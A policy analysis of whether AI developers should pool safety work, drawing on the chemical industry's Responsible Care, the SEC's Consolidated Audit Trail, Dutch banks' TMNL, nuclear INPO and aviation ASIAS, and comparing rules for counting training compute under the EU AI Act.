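Studies of councils provide little evidence on whether companies behave better when they adopt common safety rules. The best-known statistical evidence comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In the programme's early years, the association relied on members' own progress reports and peer pressure, and did not require outside certification.

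Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government whether or not they take part in the programme, so King and Lenox had the same data for members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with the normal level for its size and line of business. They followed the factories from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

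Members of the programme polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The slower improvement is the more damaging result for the programme. Dirtier companies might join because they have more to gain from a good name, which alone would explain why members polluted more. But dirtier factories usually have more cheap improvements available, so one would expect members to improve faster. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will use membership as cover for doing little.

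Later work partly confirms this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed American chemical plants until 2001 and tried to correct for which kinds of company chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But their companion study found that membership cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds.

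A possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. A company would then follow the parts of a voluntary code that protect its own interests and neglect the rest. If that holds for AI, developers would probably cooperate willingly on protecting their models from theft or on stopping agents from damaging the developers' own systems. A code without penalties would do less to make them test for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

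The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory, and other industries have gone further. In nuclear power, for example, operators inspect one another's plants. Studies of Responsible Care's early years don't show which penalty would have been enough, but they suggest that a joint AI standards body should publish comparable results for members and non-members, because researchers needed the government's pollution data to find that members lagged behind non-members.

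### From councils to AI developers

*To share or not to share?* (Elston, 2015), a policy memo for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, sorts office services by how much the provider and customer have to talk to each other. Elston calls a service "data-light" if it is much the same everywhere and needs little daily contact. A "data-heavy" service needs continuing discussion with a customer whose work the provider has to understand. He recommends sharing data-light services and keeping data-heavy ones in-house or in small partnerships.

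Writing a rule for counting compute or a list of fields for logs requires little information from each developer. Reading an agent's transcript requires much more, because the reader needs to know the agent's task, its tools and what its developer would consider normal. Safety evaluation includes both kinds of work. A standard test suite can run on any model with modest help from the developer, but testing one company's safeguards takes weeks of conversation with the people who built them.

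This distinction alone may not be a reliable guide, because English councils saved nothing measurable by sharing tax collection, which is about as standard as office work gets. Sharing seems to save money when a standard task also needs an expensive asset that one organisation can't fully use. On that evidence, a secure test environment or a laboratory for controlled trials is a better candidate for pooling than a team of experts, whose work resembles the professional services that English councils gained nothing by sharing. This comparison may understate the case for pooling experts, though, because councils can hire another accountant, but there may not be enough people who understand both biological weapons and language models for every developer to have its own team.

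The effect of size probably applies to AI developers too. The municipalities that gained most from sharing a service were too small to run it efficiently alone, whereas frontier developers are large companies that may already have reached the size beyond which more scale stops helping. If so, most of the savings from a shared evaluator would go to smaller developers. Nobody has measured what that size is for AI evaluation.

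Even a developer that joins may not save much if it keeps its own team. Elston and Dixon cite research on clients of shared offices that ran "shadow teams" to duplicate the provider's work. AI developers have better reasons to duplicate work than most councils do, because they need quick results during training and a second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes. But they would then get more protection at about the same cost, as New York's fire services did.

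Sharing services may be worthwhile even if the savings are doubtful. In *Do shared services improve resilience?*, Elston reports mixed evidence that English district councils with shared services coped better during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers might likewise pay more for an outside evaluator because regulators and customers trust its findings more than the developer's own. In that case, they should judge the evaluator by the quality and independence of its tests, and not promise that it will cut costs.

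Adapting systems is likely to be harder in AI. Payroll changes slowly, yet the British departments still fell behind the technology. A shared log format or test environment has to be updated every few months for new kinds of agents, so members may never reach the stable period in which they recover the early costs. A group could reduce this problem by standardising only a few fields and letting members keep the rest of their systems, though this would save less.

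Findings about trust between partners are the least applicable to AI developers. A council gains little by learning what its neighbour spends on payroll, and it doesn't expect the neighbour to use its records to take its customers. Bel and Sebő found no clear link between a service's contracting difficulties and the savings from sharing it, but this is weak evidence about rivals who would be handing over details of unreleased models. Competition may discourage sharing even among towns in New York, which compete for development, though the evidence is weak. Only 11% of governments that provide planning and zoning share it, compared with 54% for fire services. But 37% share economic development, about the same as for water and sewers, although towns compete there too.

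AI developers could avoid the weakest feature of the council studies by recording what each service costs them before they share it, and by letting someone outside the scheme compare their later costs with those of companies that didn't join. But there are too few frontier developers for a regression like the ones above, so even good records would provide only a handful of cases.

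## Case histories from finance, nuclear power and aviation

Rivals in several industries have already pooled records or inspections. American stock exchanges keep a common log of orders, and five Dutch banks combined their payment records to look for money laundering. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and American airlines send flight data to a non-profit company for analysis. The exchanges' log cost many times what they had planned, and the banks stopped combining records when the law changed. The nuclear and aviation schemes have been more stable, but each failed to prevent a serious danger that its inspections or records could have revealed.

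### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. The "flash crash" temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025). Shares trade on many competing exchanges, and regulators had no single record from which to reconstruct the crash.

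The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, did have some older tools. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators could ask brokers for lists of completed trades, but these left out orders that traders had changed or cancelled. Shares and options had separate logs. To combine records from different sources, staff had to convert them to one format and match them on a shared field, or by hand if there was none.

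In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices brokers, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail together. Brokers and exchanges report when a broker receives an order, where the broker sends it, and whether someone changes, cancels or completes it. The central system links the reports on each order under one identifier. If a broker splits an order between two exchanges and cancels one half, regulators can see that both halves belong to the same order. This helps them investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to move the price and then cancels them.

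The exchanges and FINRA own the system in equal shares through a joint company. Regulatory staff at the exchanges, FINRA and the SEC can search the data, but only for regulatory work, so an exchange may not use it to study a competitor's business.

The owners first hired Thesys Technologies to build the system, which A-Team Insight calls a surprising choice. FINRA had also bid and already ran the older log for shares. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline in November 2017, and the delays frustrated the SEC, according to Cherry Bekaert's *FINRA to Operate Consolidated Audit Trail System*. The owners dropped Thesys in early 2019. Their joint company, CAT NMS (2019), then announced in February that they had chosen FINRA, which did not take part in the vote. The system began operating in 2020, and the owners declared it complete in July 2024, twelve years after the rule.

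### Why the log cost so much

| | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, with the system unfinished |
| Yearly running cost | About $56 million | $248 million budgeted for 2025, $156 million for 2026 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The number of records explains much of the running cost. Electronic trading grew far faster than the planners expected, especially in options, where the typical number of price quotes rose from 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The plan implied a running cost of about $3.80 per million records, while dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. The plan and the later figures may not count records in exactly the same way, but the shared log was probably cheaper per record than planned.

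A common store of AI logs would face the same risk, because agents can produce records much faster than people do. A budget based on this year's use could be far too small within two years. Trading volume does less to explain the construction cost, which reached eight times the SEC's highest estimate.

The owners eventually cut costs by collecting and keeping less data. An amendment approved in March 2026 caps spending and lets them delete all data more than three years old, relax some processing deadlines and stop producing provisional links between records. The SEC expected these changes to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). Many of these savings came from dropping features that the designers could have left out at the start.

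### Who pays and who decides

The exchanges paid for the whole system at first. The SEC did not settle how brokers would contribute until 2023, when it approved the fifth proposal. That plan divided the cost of each trade equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. But it let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers, so brokers could end up paying for everything.

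Brokers sit on an advisory committee but cannot vote on the budget. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan in court. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Bid to Pause Fees for SEC Market Surveillance Tool* (2024) reports that the court refused to suspend the fees while it considered the case. In July 2025, however, the court struck down the plan. Brasher wrote that the arrangement could create a "classic free-rider problem", since exchanges that could pass on the whole bill would have little reason to control it. He also faulted the SEC for relying on its 2016 economic analysis after costs had risen so much.

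The exchanges also disagree among themselves. Each has one vote, but some companies own several exchanges, and FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Giving brokers a vote would not be simple, because another appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law allows only exchanges and bodies like FINRA to vote on such committees.

A new funding plan in March 2026, which expires in March 2028, kept the three-way split but banned exchanges from charging brokers a separate fee to recover their own third. On a budget of $156 million, brokers would still pay $104 million. The same two challengers sued again, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports them.

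By 2026 brokers had received invoices for $173.1 million of the $212.0 million the company wanted from them for costs before 2022, and a filing with the SEC sought the remaining $39.0 million. The exchanges cover their share of past costs by cancelling loans they made to the joint company (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026). In February the SEC declined to act immediately to stop the company spending money it had collected under the rejected plan (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026).

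These disputes are coordination costs in the cost formula, and the 2016 estimates for building and running the system left them out. A group of AI developers could avoid some of them by agreeing how to split the bill before construction starts and giving those who pay a vote on the budget.

### Removing the names

The original plan also called for a database of investors' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Critics feared theft and government surveillance. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that a lawsuit in Texas accused the SEC of enabling "dystopian surveillance".

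The SEC reduced the personal data it required in stages. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted the names and addresses of American individuals, and in January 2026 it allowed the owners to delete the personal details they already held. The system now gives each customer a code, which lets regulators follow one customer across brokers and exchanges, but they must request names from the broker separately. This adds a step to investigations, but a breach of the central log would expose much less personal data.

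An AI log store could copy this design. Analysts could follow the same coded user or agent across several developers and ask the relevant developer for an identity only when they had a reason. But codes would hide identities less effectively in AI, because the text of a conversation can reveal who wrote it even after the developer removes the name.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. It concluded that the system was still necessary but had been difficult to run because 29 organisations owned it, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Congress would fund the system, and the SEC would recover the money through fees on exchanges, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors. SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, had called for direct SEC control in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Any change was unlikely before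 late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

The exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). FINRA had shut down the older log for shares in 2021. The common log had therefore become useful enough that its owners wanted to keep it, but its users also could no longer return to the older one.

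### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Banks must look for signs of money laundering, but launderers can spread their payments over several banks. Suppose a company receives cash payments at one bank, sends the money to a second company at another bank, and gets it back through a third. Each bank sees money arrive and leave, which is normal for a business. Someone with all three sets of records would see that the money returned to the company that sent it.

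AML Intelligence (2023) cites an estimate that about €16 billion of criminal money passes through the Netherlands each year. The banks also had their own reasons to act. In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, paid €775 million to settle a case over its failure to prevent money laundering.

ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank began studying a joint system for monitoring transactions in 2019. In July 2020 they set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), an independent company with the five banks as shareholders, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that the banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. TMNL started with corporate clients, and the consultancy Deloitte helped design the system, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead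 with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020).

To protect customers, the banks pseudonymised their records before sending them, replacing identifying details with codes. TMNL searched the coded payments for unusual patterns and alerted the banks involved. Each bank could then identify its own customer, investigate and decide whether to report the case to the authorities. The codes had to match across banks so that TMNL could follow money from one to another, but this also let TMNL build a detailed picture of a business's payments without knowing its name.

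Pinsent Masons describes TMNL as an addition to each bank's own monitoring, so the banks were paying for better detection and still bore the cost of doing the work themselves. There is little evidence that detection improved. Analysts could see patterns across banks that no single bank could see, but Tweakers' *Nederlandse banken stoppen met collectieve transactiemonitoring*, a report on the closure, gives no count of the criminal networks that TMNL found. Even a count of alerts would not be enough to judge TMNL's detection without knowing how many led to convictions and how many wasted investigators' time.

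Privacy advocates objected to the whole approach. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* argues that banks are meant to be gatekeepers who report suspicious customers, and that large-scale joint monitoring made them more like detectives. Most of the businesses whose payments TMNL analysed had presumably done nothing wrong.

Dutch law did not permit collective monitoring when the banks founded TMNL, but they expected parliament to change it. Meanwhile the European Union was writing a single anti-money-laundering regulation for all its members. TMNL invited more banks to join in November 2023. Three months later a Dutch newspaper reported that the scheme conflicted with the planned regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*.

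The regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to pool payment data only where they suspect a high risk of money laundering. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* describes the same limit on a joint data facility. TMNL instead searched ordinary payments to find out which customers were risky. Under the new rule, a launderer who looked harmless to every bank would never enter the shared data.

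In July 2024, three years before the regulation would take effect, the banks decided to wind down TMNL, which employed about 60 people. *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported that the news shocked compliance staff across Europe and that the banks would look for a model that fitted the new law. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) listed TMNL among failed earlier initiatives but identified room for narrower partnerships under the European rules.

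AI developers that wanted to search one another's logs for coordinated misuse would face a similar choice. A shared store of all conversations could reveal a criminal who uses three companies' models for different parts of one plan, but it would contain mostly innocent people's data. Sharing only records that one developer had already flagged would be easier to defend legally, but it would miss plans whose separate parts look harmless. TMNL's history suggests developers should settle this question with regulators before hiring staff and building the system.

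### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania about the event. Eighteen months later, they made much the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted.

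The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, and the members own INPO and fund it through fees. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from all the plants and sends out warnings about those that could happen elsewhere.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, usually about every two years. A team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks on site, where they watch operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and interview managers. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The company's chief executive receives the full report, but the public does not see it. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator,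 can read the findings but do not publish them.

Joseph Rees explains in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that competitors' opinions mattered because a badly run plant threatened the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO used this fear by discussing plants' ratings at private meetings of chief executives, where the head of a poorly rated plant had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering.

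Financial incentives reinforce this peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a member-owned insurer, requires nuclear operators to belong to INPO and considers their inspection scores when it sets premiums, so a bad score costs a company money even if its executives don't care what other executives think. Operators also share liability more directly under federal law. If the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $100 million per reactor.

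Peer pressure alone did not work at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a damning account of how its executives had ignored the warnings, and the top two executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant when persuasion failed.

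American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. Unplanned automatic shutdowns also became far less common. This improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and many owners later sold their plants to specialised companies. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation raised operating performance by about 10%. Because every company joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with American non-members, as they did in the study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

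Inspectors also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the plant that had produced the unheeded warning in 1977. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while the NRC and INPO were each sending their own inspectors to the plant, and neither group recognised the danger in time.

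Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge INPO's work. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for access to INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also keeps residents near a plant from finding out its score.

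In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill called for the oil industry to create its own safety institute but doubted that simply copying INPO would work. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators and worry more about revealing it to competitors. When INPO began, most of its members sold electricity in separate regions with little or no competition. AI developers are more like the oil companies, since they sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Engineers visiting from a rival to review safety might learn more about how an unreleased model works than about how safe it is.

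### Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing

Airlines compete for the same passengers, yet they share detailed records of their mistakes. In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA plane off New York together killed 340 people. A presidential commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed a joint safety team to pursue it.

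The team had good reports on crashes, but crashes were becoming too rare to reveal new dangers. In 2007 the FAA launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme to look for warning signs in ordinary flights. The FAA pays MITRE, a non-profit research company, to hold and analyse the data, and airlines pay to collect their own. Participation is voluntary, but within a decade more than 40 airlines had joined, covering nearly all American airline flights.

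The airlines supply two main kinds of data. Recorders on each plane measure its speed, height, engine settings and much else many times a minute, which shows, for example, whether it approached a runway too fast. Pilots, mechanics and other staff submit written reports, which can explain why something happened. MITRE combines both with radar tracks and weather records.

Staff would have little reason to report their own mistakes if they could lose their licences for doing so. Under the reporting programme, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA addresses the mistake through training or other corrections instead of punishing the employee. This protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. A separate FAA rule limits the use of flight-recorder data for punishment, and a 2012 law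 protects both the reports and the recorder data from public disclosure.

MITRE removes the names of airlines and crews from the results it shares. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landings with the industry average, but it can't look up a competitor's rate. A board with members from government and industry decides what to study. The FAA's local inspectors have had limited access to the confidential data, a restriction that the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised in 2013. Limiting access encourages airlines to contribute, but it keeps useful information from inspectors.

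In one early study, analysts combined data from several airlines on cockpit alarms that warn of nearby hills or mountains. They found clusters of alarms over northern California, where standard routes took planes close enough to high ground to set them off. A single airline might have blamed its own pilots or equipment, but the pooled data pointed to the routes, which the FAA could change for everyone.

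The joint safety team reported that the risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS existed for only the last part of that period, so earlier work, including better cockpit equipment and training, deserves most of the credit. From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines, apart from small commuter planes, had no crash that killed more than one person. ASIAS may have helped, but nobody can measure how many crashes would have happened without it.

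That record ended when a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Within weeks, crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The investigators found the pattern in existing voluntary safety reports and FAA data. Although the country had one of the world's best systems for collecting warnings, the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

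An AI incident exchange would need someone with a duty to act on its findings by a set deadline. Otherwise, developers could spend years building a database that correctly predicts an accident and still fail to prevent it.

### What the four cases have in common

All four schemes are famous, so they can't show how often pooling succeeds. Rivals that discussed a joint service and gave up leave few records, and a small arrangement that saves its members a little money each year attracts less attention than a $518 million database or a nuclear accident. Comparing the four can suggest which conditions help, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of each condition.

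| | Audit trail | TMNL | INPO | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Required by SEC rule | Voluntary, later incompatible with EU law | Voluntary, with pressure from insurer and regulator | Voluntary, with legal protection for reports |
| Shared cost of one member's accident | Limited | Limited, since each bank answers for its own failures | Very high | Moderate, through public fear of flying |
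| Operator | Subsidiary of FINRA, a co-owner | Company owned by the banks | Body owned by plant operators | Outside non-profit |
| Sensitivity of shared data | High, reduced by removing names | High even with codes | High, mainly for reputation | High, reduced by removing names |
| Position in 2026 | In use, but the SEC wants to take it over | Closed | In use | In use |

Compulsion gets everyone to participate, so no member can take warnings without sending any, but it does not make the members agree on a budget. The audit trail had the clearest legal mandate of the four and the longest fight over money. INPO and ASIAS had willing members but also relied on incentives. A nuclear plant that left INPO would have trouble getting insurance, and an airline employee who hid a mistake would lose the protection that came with reporting it. For AI, the incentives might be cheaper insurance for developers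 that accept inspections, or lighter penalties for incidents that they report promptly.

Shared liability seems to explain much of INPO's strength, and AI developers have only some of it. Several companies faced questions about their agents after the break-ins of 2026, and a worse accident could bring new restrictions on all of them. But no law makes one developer pay for damage that another's model causes, and customers may respond to a small accident by switching to a rival. Developers would then have more reason to share warnings about catastrophic failures than about everyday ones.

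A neutral operator helps when members fear sharing data with one another. MITRE does not compete with airlines, so an airline can give it data that it would never send to another airline. But an operator can be neutral between members without being independent of the industry. INPO treats its members evenly, but the industry pays for it and keeps its findings private. The NRC, which inspects the same plants and answers to the government, protects the public. An evaluator that AI developers owned jointly would likewise need a regulator able to check its work. FINRA, which also appears in proposals for AI oversight, has overlapping roles. It part-owns the audit trail, runs it through a subsidiary and regulates the brokers who pay for it.

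Data are easiest to pool when they contain no secrets, as with the public logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. AI logs and test results contain many secrets, so it matters how they are disguised. The audit trail could drop customers' names and still track orders, because regulators rarely need to know who a customer is until they suspect a crime. ASIAS can hide an airline's identity because dozens of airlines contribute data on similar flights. There are only five or six frontier developers, so anyone in the field could probably tell which one sent an anonymous report about an unusual agent or a very large training run. Developers could share less detail, wait until the information is out of date, or invite smaller companies to join so that each report has more possible sources.

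## Counting compute by a common rule

A common rule for counting compute is probably the easiest form of pooling to start with, and developers in Europe already have one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 on how to estimate that total. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that break their obligations up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The details of the count therefore matter a lot to a developer whose model is near the threshold.

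### Two estimates of one training run

The first method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. Training means running text through the model and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. On the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, takes about four. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

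training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold.

If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six, and the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% above the threshold, though the finished model is the same. The Commission lets developers leave out this recomputation, so the example stays below the threshold under its rule.

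The second method is the earlier formula based on chips, running time, peak speed and utilisation. Suppose the same run took 6.25 million chip-hours, or 2.25 × 10^10 chip-seconds, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the total is again 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods agree only because the 40% excludes recomputation. A meter that recorded every operation would show 53% utilisation for the same run, and the formula would then give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's formula specifies only average utilisation, so a developer that uses the raw reading from its chips will count recomputation it could have left out.

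The methods can also disagree for other reasons. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so using the full parameter count in the first formula overstates the compute. Long documents need extra operations that the formula leaves out. Chip-hours include time lost to crashes and restarts, and a chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number.

One of the Commission's examples seems to show a large disagreement between the two methods. The Commission estimates that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach this total, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. It seems more likely that utilisation was well below 50%, or that the chips spent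 much of the time on other work, than that the developer used that much data.

Measured utilisation is better than an assumed figure, but developers don't always have it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models trained on Nvidia's B200 chips, follows the Commission's hardware formula and gives a separate breakdown for each model. The developer measured utilisation at each stage of training the small model and used those values to estimate the total for the large one. If the large model used the chips less efficiently than the small one, its reported total is too high.

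The Commission accepts any method the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of its reported figure, partly because developers have to make some estimates before training ends. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer could follow the guidelines in good faith and still report a total on the wrong side of the threshold.

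### Three sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out seven principles for measuring training compute in a May 2024 *Issue Brief*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven others, meant to stop developers from gaming the count. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

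| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Discarded runs | Left out | Failed experiments left out if they teach only the staff | Counted |
| Synthetic data (training data written by a model) | Not mentioned | Counted, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Counted |
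| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Left out | Counted |
| Open resources | Not mentioned | Public synthetic data left out, reused model weights counted | Left out, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out if they serve only to reduce risk |
| Estimates | Either method, and shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% | Any method within 30% | Allowed where exact figures are impractical |
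| Reports | Only the best variant of each base model in a period such as six months | A record of method, assumptions and uncertainty | An itemised account that an auditor can check |

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the Commission's draft, which they say counted teacher models, but the final guidelines don't count them. A teacher is a large model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model can learn from these answers with far less training than it would otherwise need, so leaving out the teacher's training understates the compute used to produce a capable model. Casper and colleagues give the example of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say that DeepSeek built V3 partly by distilling a more powerful model, R1, and that the budget left out R1's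 training.

The Commission's final text counts the computation a teacher model uses to generate private training data. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model has a freely available model of the same size generate 6 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best 1 trillion for training and publishes none of it. Generating text takes only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the rejected text as well, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If it counted only the text the developer kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would also count the recomputation, for a total of 1.32 × 10^25 before adding any discarded runs. Under the Forum's principles, the developer could probably report 9 × 10^24.

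Recomputation could be left out because legislators use compute as a rough measure of what a model can do, and repeating a calculation doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues reply that each exclusion gives developers a way to hide computation. Hiding it as recomputation seems difficult, because an auditor who knows the model's size can work out how much recomputation to expect. Excluding the training of a teacher model leaves a much larger gap, because an auditor can't detect that training from the student's own training run.

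The rules also differ on whether to count the compute behind open resources. If a developer builds an existing open model's weights (its trained parameters) into its own model, the Commission adds the compute that trained those weights. Casper and colleagues would leave it out because anyone can use the open model for free and its records may be unreliable. But they worry that a developer could release a half-finished model, continue training it and count only the later training. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself had released within about six months before starting work.

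An itemised report makes these disagreements matter less. If a developer lists the main run, recomputation, synthetic data, teacher models and discarded runs on separate lines, each regulator can add up the lines its law covers. Casper and colleagues want each line to include the purpose of the work, the calculation and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost, which would catch a developer that buys expensive human-written data instead of using chips to generate it.

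Any common rule will need updating. The European Commission's draft suggested treating a model as general-purpose from around 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's final criterion is ten times higher and also requires that the model can generate language, images or video from text. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when practical experience requires it, while Casper and colleagues want updates every three or six months. Frequent updates would keep the rule current, but each one could force developers to change their records, as happened with the British government's shared software.

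The counting rule also matters less than the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training compute. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, whereas counting full recomputation raises a total by only a third. Developers have the most reason to dispute the count when their models are close to whichever cap becomes law.

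### Counting compute by purpose

Total training compute leaves out much of what a developer does with its chips. The regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attach duties only to training compute, even though a trained model can often solve harder problems when it uses more compute to answer. The paper recommends keeping training thresholds as a first filter for models that may be dangerous, and using other rules for what happens after training.

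Some developers have begun to classify their compute by purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures for outsiders, including how the company allocates compute. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week, and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July 2026 and lists alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (studying how models work internally) and evaluations among the safety work.

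The 6% is a share of research compute, not of all Anthropic's compute. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people work on safety or how well they do it. A single week may also be unusual, because one large training run could lower the safety share without any cut in safety work.

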